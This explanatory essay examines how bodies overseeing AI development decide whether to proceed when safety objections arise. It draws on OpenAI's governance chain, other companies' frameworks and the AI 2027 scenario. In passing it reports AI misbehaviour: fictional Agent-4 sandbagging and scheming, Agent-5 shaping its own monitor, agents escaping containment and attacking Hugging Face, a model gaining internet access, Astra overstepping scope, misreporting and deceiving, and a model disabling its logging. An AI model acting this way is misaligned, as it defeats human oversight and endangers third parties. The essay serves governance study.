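# When a majority overrules a safety objection: designing the bodies that oversee powerful AI systems

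## The decision, the bodies that take it and the terms used

Companies that build powerful AI systems repeatedly have to decide whether to keep training a model, let their own staff use it or release it to the public. Several people usually take part in such a decision, and they do not always agree that the system is safe. When most want to proceed and a few object, the result depends partly on the evidence and partly on the rules of the body making the decision.

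*AI 2027*, a month-by-month story published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, depicts such a disagreement in detail. By September 2027 in the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a system that does AI research better than any human, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. Agent-4 performs better on some alignment tasks (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) after testers add random noise to it, which suggests it had been underperforming on purpose. Probes, tools that read a model's internal activity, also flag thoughts about deception and takeover, but they sometimes raise false alarms, so the evidence remains circumstantial.

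After a leak to the press, the government and the company set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees. The worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead. As a compromise, the chief executive proposes giving Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

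*AI 2027* splits into two endings here. In the "race" ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue internal use of Agent-4, and in the "slowdown" ending it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Two members changing sides would account for the difference. Neither vote gives the researchers all they asked for. Even in the slowdown ending, Agent-4 keeps running at first, and OpenBrain only locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down later, after researchers have questioned isolated copies and caught them in contradictory lies. The committee also tightens its own procedure in that ending, so that any change to the Spec, OpenBrain's written rules for how its models should behave, needs sign-off from the full committee.

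The events in *AI 2027*, including the vote count, are invented, so they are not evidence of how real committees vote. The story also can't show how often safety objections are correct, because Agent-4 is misaligned in both endings. Many other branches were explored, and *AI 2027* does not recommend the slowdown ending as a roadmap, although it presents slowing down as a better choice than racing. The group that published the story made its recommendation later, and according to Axios' *First look* (2026), it now proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a 2026 variant of the story, has no vote, and the President orders OpenBrain to terminate every running copy of Agent-4.

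### The decisions

A go/no-go decision is a decision whether to proceed with a training run, an internal use or a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) follows the same three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Decisions to pause or resume also count, since both can come up at any stage.

| Decision | What the body can still reverse | What it cannot reverse |
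|---|---|---|
| Continue training | It can stop the run and return to a saved copy of the model | Anything the model did outside its test environment |
| Use internally | It can withdraw staff access | Leaked secrets, and influence on work the model has already shaped |
| Release | It can cut off access through the company's own servers | Copies of published model weights (the numbers that make up the model), and harm to users |
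| Pause | It can lift the pause | Lost time, and possibly a lost lead |
| Resume | It can pause again | Whatever happened in between |

Continuing to train a model is the easiest of these steps to reverse for the model itself, but the effects on other people can be harder to undo. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, concerns agents that ran on experimental OpenAI models. In July 2026, they reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. No release decision came before the attack. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training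 by reward). Somebody would then have to decide to continue a run that might previously have gone on by default.

A model can act on more systems when a company uses it internally. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI's staff can connect models to Slack, code, internal infrastructure and a wider part of the internet. The race ending of *AI 2027* describes an extreme case, in which OpenBrain uses Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, inside the company, and Agent-5 designs much of the system that is supposed to monitor it. If the company withdrew access at that point, it would be left with tools it could no longer trust.

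Pausing and resuming are separate decisions, as a recent halt at OpenAI shows. On 20 September 2026 a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, for 11 days according to IT之家. The company has since built a "control room" that can cut off further model outputs from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order. This makes a pause quick to carry out, but it cannot retrieve anything that has already left the company's systems. Resuming is a go decision with the same possible consequences as the original one, and a body that votes only on new projects would never vote on it.

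### The bodies

A decision right is the recognised power to advise on, approve, block or reverse a particular decision. Five kinds of body may hold one:

- An internal advisory group consists of employees who review the evidence and recommend a course. The advice need not be a plain yes or no. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the recommendations range from approving deployment to asking for further evaluation or stronger protections.
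- A chief executive, alone or with other senior managers, can decide quickly and usually controls the staff and computing power that the decision concerns. The same person also answers for revenue and for keeping up with competitors.
- A board committee is a small group of directors. It may approve decisions itself or only oversee the managers who take them, and it depends on those managers for much of its information.
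- An outside trust stands apart from the company's shareholders and managers. It typically acts at one remove, by choosing or removing directors, and so may have no say on a particular release.
- A regulator draws its power from law. Depending on the law, it may demand documents, set conditions, impose fines or forbid a release.

An observer can learn little about a body's decision right from its name. One company's "safety committee" may be able to block a release, while another's can only write a memo about it. OpenBrain's Oversight Committee fits none of the five kinds neatly, because company leaders and government employees both sit on it and manage the project jointly.

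Some outsiders influence these decisions without having the right to take them. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from the inside, though OpenAI still makes the decisions. Lawmakers can also shape a company's procedures well before any regulator intervenes. In May, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Courts are usually the last to become involved. In the California case, months after the attack, the Attorney General is asking a judge to order changes at OpenAI.

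### Outvoted, overruled or never asked

A safety objection is a stated claim, with reasons, that going ahead carries an unacceptable risk of harm. An override is a decision to go ahead despite such an objection. People use "override" loosely for three different events, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a committee of ten, each with an equal vote, decides 6–4 to continue. This is an override, because the committee has heard the minority's safety objection and goes ahead anyway. The slowdown ending also has a losing minority of four, but those four wanted to go faster, so the majority did not override a safety objection. A 6–4 count alone therefore does not show whether an override took place.

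An executive can reject advice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. If the leadership went ahead against a recommendation to wait, it would override the advisers without a vote, and it could do so even if they were unanimous. Raising the number of votes needed for approval would not help the advisers, because their votes do not decide the matter. They would need a veto (the power to block a decision that others support) or somebody above the executive to appeal to.

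The third event is that nobody asks the body to decide. This is not an override, because nobody with a decision right has considered the objection and set it aside. In the race ending of "AI 2027", the committee votes 6–4 on Agent-4. OpenBrain later deploys the far more capable Agent-5 internally "after some debate". "AI 2027" describes no committee vote on this more consequential step, so it apparently went ahead without one. Meanwhile, the alignment team's urgent memos join a pile that the company is already ignoring.

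Outsiders can find it hard to sort real events into these categories. In the complaint against OpenAI, the Attorney General of California alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. No court has tested the allegation. Managers who ignored the signs would have judged them and carried on, which comes close to an override. But if staff missed them, there was no objection to vote on, and no voting rule would have made a difference.

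### Misses, false stops and what an outcome proves

A go/no-go decision can be wrong in two ways. It can let an unsafe system go ahead (a miss) or hold back a safe one (a false stop).

| | The system was unsafe | The system was safe |
|---|---|---|
| The body goes ahead | Miss | Correct go |
| The body holds back | Correct stop | False stop |

"Unsafe" here means that the system carried an unacceptable risk, whether or not harm followed. A miss can therefore go unnoticed for a long time, or forever. False stops are even harder to detect, because a company that keeps a system switched off does not find out how it would have behaved. The company does see what it loses by waiting. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses its lead, and if Agent-4 had been harmless, the company would have seen that loss but not the mistake that caused it.

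It is tempting to judge an override by what happened next, and a small calculation shows why this works badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committee cannot tell whether a release carries a 10% or a 1% chance of serious harm, and thinks the two equally likely. It overrides an objection, releases the system, and nothing goes wrong. A clean result had a 90% chance in the first case and a 99% chance in the second. The probability that the objectors were right about the higher risk becomes

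0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48%

so it has barely moved from 50%. The committee would need 24 comparable releases in a row, all without an accident, to push the figure below 10%. A single accident weighs far more: it raises the probability of the higher risk to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%. Even then the accident does not prove the decision wrong. A body that accepts a true risk of 1% for a benefit worth having will still see harm about once in a hundred times.

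The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone suspects it. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 acts more cautiously after the vote so as not to prove the worried people right. When Agent-5 later seeks more autonomy, the committee is easy to persuade, partly because "nothing bad has happened since". If a dangerous system and a safe one would both produce months without an incident, those months don't help the company tell which one it has.

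A decision has to be judged on what the body knew at the time, what it could have found out with reasonable effort, and how it weighed the possible harm against the benefit. By that standard, the fictional committee's vote to continue is open to criticism regardless of how the story ends. The probes might have been wrong, so voting to continue on uncertain evidence was not unreasonable in itself. But in *AI 2027*, the researchers' case also included experiments on models with deliberately built-in flaws, which had indicated that OpenBrain's methods could not reliably detect or remove scheming. The compromise relied on more training and monitoring of much the same kind. When the warning signs went away after some quick fixes, the leadership was reassured, although its own researchers had already given it a reason not to be.

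### What outsiders can see

To judge real decisions this way, we need a record of who objected, why, and what answer they received. AI companies rarely publish votes or dissents. They do publish rules, safety reports and accounts of incidents, which show who may decide and sometimes what they decided.

Legal pressure has not necessarily produced more disclosure. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA), citing the news site CyberScoop, quotes him as saying that OpenAI sent back public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort", including detailed technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI,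 Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can publish a great deal about an incident and very little about the arguments that preceded it.

The embedded assessors may see more, but there are limits on what they can pass on. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms Apollo Research announced for its team of six, who will spend four months inside OpenAI. Apollo may publish information from its discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. An assessor would learn of an unrecorded objection in a meeting mainly from employees, and would find it hard to confirm in any other way.

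## Deciding who may approve, block or reverse

Whoever sets up an oversight body has to write down who advises on each kind of decision, who makes it and who can reverse it. OpenAI published such an arrangement in Appendix B of the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for AI capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The arrangement is a useful example because it names the bodies and their powers, and because OpenAI has since had to make several difficult decisions under it.

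### OpenAI's chain, from review to reversal

OpenAI takes a release that falls under the framework through six steps:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. It then assesses the residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards are in place).
2. The group sends the company's leadership a recommendation with its reasons.
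3. If the group needs a final decision on its own position, its chair makes it.
4. The leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any residual risk.
5. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board, can review the decision and demand reports.
6. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

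The chair decides what the advisory group recommends. If six of its seven members objected to a release and the chair disagreed with them, the group could still recommend going ahead. A chair who shares one member's worry can also make it the whole group's position. A voting rule inside the group would therefore change little unless it also bound the chair.

Leadership can also decide without the group. The appendix states this "for the avoidance of doubt" and adds that the group cannot "filibuster". The concern is reasonable, because advisers who could delay a release indefinitely by never finishing their review would have a veto that nobody had given them. But the clause is broader than it needs to be, since it doesn't require leadership to wait for the group at all. A deadline would also prevent a filibuster. If the group had not reported within, say, ten working days, leadership could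 go ahead and record that the group had made no recommendation.

The group can make some decisions itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it can choose when to request deeper testing of a model that may be close to the framework's highest danger level. These decisions come early in the process and affect what evidence everyone else will see. But the group can only recommend changes to the framework. Leadership decides on those too, so the executive whom the rules are meant to constrain can also rewrite them, unless the board intervenes.

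OpenAI also asks the group to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This particularly affects objectors, because a member who thinks no available safeguard is good enough has to explain why only a full stop would be enough, whereas a proposal for an extra filter easily meets the standard.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

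In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It describes the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks and refers readers back to Appendix B for details of deployment governance, so it leaves the decision chain unchanged.

The new framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold of thousands of deaths. It also firmly commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels until it has added safeguards that reduce the risk enough. Somebody still has to judge what is acceptable, and for that the reader has to return to Appendix B. The new framework applies to internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around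 the company's oversight.

In August, OpenAI announced a larger revision of its Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* described the change more mildly, as a plan to "evolve" the framework. On 1 September, before the rewrite was finished, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a new model, Astra, was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI made that judgement under the existing framework.

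In the April 2025 text, OpenAI had expected a different order of events, in which it would update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. The text also called for a halt to further development of a model at that level until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had met that condition for Astra. Under Appendix B, the chief executive made the final decision, which the board could reverse.

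OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no replacement among its items from 7 October to 9 November, although the company published a revised Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave) in that period. On 18 November, OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass to advance to each stage. This improves on Appendix B, which describes the advisory group's work mainly in terms of deployments. According to the same post, however, the resulting determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, while the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Because the advisory group's review is optional, someone must choose which determinations it sees. If a project's managers make that choice, the group might never see the cases most likely to cause an argument.

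### The Safety and Security Committee

The board committee at the end of the chain began with much weaker powers. When OpenAI (2024) announced it that May, its job was to make recommendations to the full board. Its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who would therefore have helped advise the board on decisions he was responsible for as an executive. Fortune (2024) pointed out that his role could attract scrutiny. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, had left OpenAI earlier that month and accused it of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products".

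Four months later, OpenAI made the committee an independent committee of the board, as described in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Altman was no longer a member. The committee and the full board also gained the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

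In late 2024 OpenAI was exploring a structure in which its nonprofit parent would own a stake in the business but no longer control it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025). More than 50 organisations asked California's Attorney General to investigate. After year-long reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI restructured in October 2025 and left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose).

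Not For Private Gain (2026), an outside group that follows the agreements, counts 20 concessions that the two states obtained in return for letting this go ahead. The group considers the most important one to be a rule that directors of the new corporation, when making safety and security decisions, may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of stockholders. When she announced the agreement, Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, also said that the Safety and Security Committee could require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. This veto is stronger than the committee's power in Appendix B, where the committee reviews decisions and the board reverses them.

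Under the mission-only duty, a director may no longer override a safety objection because the company needs revenue, but may still do so because a wide release serves humanity. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have publicly made a similar argument, writing that a safer future is one "where power is broadly distributed" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). A director who sincerely agrees with them could vote for a risky release and comply with the duty. A director motivated by the share price could cast the same vote and give the same reason. The duty will therefore probably affect what directors write in the minutes more than it affects close votes, although a written reason gives a regulator something to check.

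The committee belongs to the Foundation's board, and its chair, Kolter, is only a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*. The OpenAI Foundation has announced Paul Christiano's appointment to its board and the committee, and he has the same observer status. Observers can learn what the company's directors are planning, but the committee's influence has to come from the Foundation's control of the company and from the agreements with the two states. The advantage of this separation is that Kolter and Christiano do not help run the business whose releases they may have to stop. The separation is incomplete, however, because Bret Taylor chairs both boards.

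Christiano brings technical knowledge that a committee like this needs to question what managers tell it. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and later worked on evaluating advanced models for the US government. He is still a senior technical adviser to the government, and in that role he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This deals with one conflict of interest, but it also means the government loses his help with evaluating other companies' models.

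Critics doubt that the structure is independent enough. In a press release from the Economic Security Project, the coalition EyesOnOpenAI asked California's Attorney General to examine whether the Foundation's governance guards against conflicts and provides independent oversight of the nonprofit's assets. The Attorney General has since sued, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company. If the case reaches discovery, documents may show what the committee knew before the attack on Hugging Face and what it did about it.

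### Releasing Astra and withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

Two OpenAI decisions in September 2026 should, in principle, show how this chain works. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra after designating it Critical for cybersecurity. Later that month, it cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the second decision in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. Jain also described a trade-off, since a model that never oversteps may give up as soon as a task becomes difficult. Astra gave up less readily than earlier models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that Astra was more prone to deception than its predecessors.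 The hold applied only to Astra, not to the whole 6.1 series. OpenAI's safety news page lists a system card, the document a company publishes about a model's testing and risks, for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October.

Finding out who said no is much harder. CBS News quotes Jain and "the company" but mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's sentence about Astra reaching the Critical level begins "We now believe", and "we" could mean the advisers, the chief executive or both. OpenAI was more specific in September 2024, when it stated that the committee had reviewed the safety criteria and evaluation results for o1, an earlier model, before its launch. It didn't report whether any member had objected.

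At least three different sequences would fit the public facts about GPT-6.1 Astra:

- The safety staff judged the model unready, and the managers agreed before any formal review took place.
- The advisory group recommended against release, and the chief executive accepted the recommendation.
- The chief executive wanted to go ahead, and the committee or the board stopped him.

Only in the third case would anyone have used a power to block. In the other two, the person with the final say chose to hold the model back, which may reflect well on his judgement but doesn't show what would happen if he chose to release it. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the cautious result, but that result alone is not evidence that OpenAI's oversight works, because it may not have involved a veto.

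Jackson mainly argues that a private company should not make such a decision alone. His argument holds even if OpenAI decided well, because a company free to withhold a dangerous model is also free to release one. But an outside decision-maker would have to get most of the same evidence from the company, and get it in time to act on it.

### How other companies divide the decision

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer approved training and deployment decisions based on safety assessments. The officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether safeguards were adequate, and the board approved changes to the policy. Anthropic replaced that version with version 3 in February 2026, so the officer's powers may have changed.

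The 2024 design required a second signature alongside the chief executive's, which OpenAI's appendix does not. How useful a second signature is depends on who signs. Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, the second signatory. He had the technical knowledge and the standing to refuse, but he was also responsible for much of the research he would have been refusing.

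Anthropic also has an outside trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company. They can choose some of its directors, rising over time to a majority of the board. Anthropic was to consult the trust on changes to the scaling policy, but the trust doesn't vote on releases and couldn't choose new directors in time to stop one. Large shareholders acting together can also change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

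Google DeepMind has spread the work over several bodies. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 provided that "appropriate" governance bodies would approve the response plan once a model came close to a dangerous capability, and it gave three councils at Google and Google DeepMind as examples. That provision did not specify which council would decide if they disagreed. This flexibility is convenient for a large company, but it makes it hard for an employee with an objection to know whom to persuade.

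In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the written frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The scores measure written policy rather than practice, so they would underrate a careful company with a short policy and overrate one that ignores its elaborate policy. But an objector inside a company who can no longer count on goodwill has to rely on the written rules, and by this measure those rules are weak at all twelve companies.

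### Appointments, budgets and information

How freely a body can use its decision right depends on who appoints its members, pays for its work and supplies its information. For OpenAI the arrangements look like this:

| Body | Who chooses it | What it can do about a release | Where its information comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Leadership, for one-year terms | Recommend | Staff reports, and outside experts if the group asks for them |
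| Chief executive or designate | The board | Decide | The advisory group and other managers |
| Safety and Security Committee | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | Review, delay or halt | Briefings from leadership, and contact with the safety teams |
| Embedded outside assessors | OpenAI, by agreement | Report and publish | Internal material that OpenAI provides for each assessment |

**Who appoints and removes members.** Under Appendix B, leadership chooses the advisory group's members and chair, and may reappoint members when their one-year terms end. It can therefore remove a persistent objector without giving a reason, by waiting for the term to end and choosing someone else. OpenAI justifies the system by the need for both fresh perspectives and continuity, which are sensible aims. A company could pursue them and still protect objectors by letting the board committee appoint the chair,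 or by giving members longer, non-renewable terms. Non-renewable terms, however, would regularly remove the most experienced members. A less disruptive safeguard would be to tell the committee whenever a member leaves and whether that member had an unresolved objection.

**Who controls the budget.** Leadership also decides on the resources for carrying out the framework. A reviewer can have every formal power and still lack the staff to run a test. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Disbanding the team would not have required any change to Appendix B. The advisory group would have kept its powers but received less thorough reports. A body that depends on another team's work should therefore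 have a say in that team's budget, or at least receive notice before someone cuts it.

**Who controls the information.** The Safety and Security Committee learns about models largely through briefings from the executives it oversees. Those executives can influence its decisions without lying, by choosing what goes into a one-hour presentation. The committee can demand further reports, but its members have to know what to ask for. In 2024 OpenAI promised the committee regular contact with its safety and security teams, which gives it a second source of information. The assessors now starting work inside the company could become a third. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will have access to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. If the committee received their unedited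 findings at the same time as management did, it could compare them with management's account. The committee would be more independent still if it commissioned its own assessors, since OpenAI chose the current ones.

### What silence means

A rule on decision rights should also cover what happens when a body does not answer. A right of approval and a right of reversal both allow the body to stop a release, but if it does not answer, a project that needs its approval has to wait, while one that it can only reverse goes ahead.

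Take an invented example. A company plans 100 releases, of which 5 are unsafe. Its committee recognises 80% of the unsafe releases it examines, and it wrongly stops 10% of the safe ones. With a right of approval, it has to examine all 100:

- unsafe releases stopped: 5 × 0.80 = 4
- safe releases stopped: 95 × 0.10 = 9.5

With a right of reversal, suppose that it has time to examine only a quarter of them, chosen at random:

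- unsafe releases stopped: 5 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 1
- safe releases stopped: 95 × 0.25 × 0.10 ≈ 2.4

The right of approval prevents three more misses, but it causes about seven more false stops and makes every release wait. A real committee would do better than this with a right of reversal, because it would look first at the releases that worried it. It might also do worse with a right of approval, because members who have to get through four times as many files may start signing them without reading them properly.

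OpenAI's chain mostly treats silence as consent. Leadership can proceed without the advisory group, and the board has to act to reverse a decision. This is a reasonable default for decisions the company can undo, such as giving a small group of staff access to a model under close monitoring. It is a poor default for publishing a model's weights, because a reversal cannot bring back the copies. When a late objection would still work, a company could treat silence as approval after a fixed number of days. Otherwise, silence should count as refusal, and the company needs a deputy or a larger committee so that one person's absence does not hold up a release.

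Internal use needs its own rule because it has no launch date before which a company would normally seek approval. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, proposes that companies create an oversight board specifically for internal deployment, with a technical team to carry out the checks. Such a board would help with cases like the internal use of Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, which never came to a vote. But engineers use new models in hundreds of small ways, and no board can approve each one. It would have to decide on categories of use, such as letting a model change its own monitoring code or run overnight without supervision, and leave the rest to managers.

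### Two cases in which formal powers fell short

In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. Five days later he was back, and several of the directors who had opposed him left as the company restructured the board, according to the Los Angeles Times.

People still disagree about why OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, said in a May 2024 interview that he had on several occasions given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust and not concerns about product safety. These accounts overlap, because directors who believe they are getting false information about safety will lose trust, whether or not they have a particular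 dangerous product in mind. But the episode is not a clear case of an override, because nobody has shown that the board was trying to stop a specific release.

The OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive shows how a legal power can fail. The board had the right to dismiss him, but the decision was undone without a court ruling. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. If the directors had kept to their decision, they could have been left with very few staff. A board in that position can prevail only if enough staff and investors accept that it may be right, and OpenAI's board had explained very little to them.

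Dismissal was also a drastic way to handle a disagreement about oversight. A board that can only keep or remove the chief executive will tolerate a lot before it acts, and when it does act, it puts the whole company at risk. The following year, OpenAI's committee received the authority to delay a single release, a smaller power that directors can use without starting a crisis. It is still unknown whether that authority would hold up against a determined chief executive who has the staff's support.

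In the second case, nobody consulted the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI and Microsoft had jointly set up to review important releases. In June 2024 Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. The account came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that some of the results had come from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

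On paper, this board had the better kind of right, since a release needed its approval. But the right depended on people remembering or choosing to ask, and Microsoft had its own access to the model and could put it in its own search engine. Somebody may also have thought that a small trial did not count as a release. It is unclear from the reports whether this was a misunderstanding or a deliberate shortcut, but the remedies would be much the same. The rules should state how many outside users turn a trial into a release. The software that makes a model available should also refuse to do so without a recorded approval, so that a team that forgets to ask is stopped before the model reaches users. If two companies hold copies of the same model, both need this check.

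### What law and public promises require

Legislators have started to ask companies to name who is responsible, but have mostly let the companies choose who can block a decision. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and independently checking serious risks, and to give those responsible enough staff, money and information. OpenAI responded in its Frontier Governance Framework by making OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for compliance with the code. That company's board oversees serious risks for EU purposes. Another entity, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for compliance in California.

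California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes the internal governance they will use to implement it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said in Fortune (2026) that a company must adopt a safety plan, be honest about it and follow it, but may choose what the plan says and change it later. He accused OpenAI of failing to meet even that standard with GPT-5.3-Codex. Violations could bring millions of dollars in penalties.

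A law of this type punishes a company for departing from its own rules, so a company with weak rules will find it easier to comply. Appendix B allows OpenAI's chief executive to ignore the Safety Advisory Group, so doing so violates no rule. If OpenAI promised that no release would go ahead without the group's approval, ignoring the group could become a violation. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer "may review" to "must approve" when they draft the next version. Regulators could remove part of that incentive by setting a minimum, such as one named person outside the chief executive's control who can delay a release.

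The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026, comes closer to such a minimum in content but lacks legal force. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026). OpenAI has linked its embedded assessments to the accord, in which it says it "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls" (quoted in ITPro). An assessor can report an inadequate control, but the voluntary accord cannot compel the company to wait until the problem is fixed.

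These layers have also added boards. Since the restructuring, OpenAI has had the Foundation's board with its safety committee, the board of OpenAI Group and, for European purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland. Appendix B, which predates the restructuring, refers only to "the Board". The Foundation controls OpenAI Group, so its committee should prevail in a dispute between those two. It is less clear what would happen if the Irish directors considered a model too risky for Europe but the committee was willing to release it everywhere else. OpenAI could hold the model back in Europe, but that would not protect Europeans from a cyberattack launched with it from another continent.

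## Raising an objection so that it is heard

Engineers and testers are often the first to notice that a model is misbehaving, but most of them have no seat on the body that decides what happens to it. Their objection has to reach that body in a form it can act on, and then be taken seriously in a meeting where most people may already want to go ahead. Spaceflight and nuclear regulation have long had formal channels for getting an objection to the right people, and psychologists have studied for forty years how groups use information that only a few members hold.

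### What a usable objection contains

A committee can do little with "I don't think this model is safe", because the sentence gives it nothing to check. A usable objection has five parts, shown here with an invented example about letting a coding model run overnight inside a company:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The harm feared | The model copies confidential code to an outside server while nobody is watching |
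| The evidence | In 4 of 200 test runs it switched off its own logging; the records are attached |
| A probability or range | Between 1% and 10% within three months of overnight use |
| What would change the objector's mind | No repeat in 1,000 further runs, including runs in which the model has no sign that it is under test |
| The least restrictive remedy | No overnight use until those runs are finished; supervised daytime use can continue |

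The probability matters because one listener may take "a serious risk" to mean 1% and another 30%. But some people with a well-founded worry will not want to put a number on it, and strictly requiring one would silence them. The body can accept a wide range, or ask a risk analyst to help the objector work one out.

An objector who says what would change their mind gives the managers something to do other than argue. In the example, the managers could order the 1,000 runs. If all of them came out clean, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%, using the common rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of clean runs. That conclusion holds only if the model doesn't behave differently when it suspects a test.

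The proposed remedy is the part of an objection most open to abuse. A body that always picks the mildest option will never stop anything, so an objector who believes only a full stop would work should explain why smaller steps would fail.

### NASA's formal dissent

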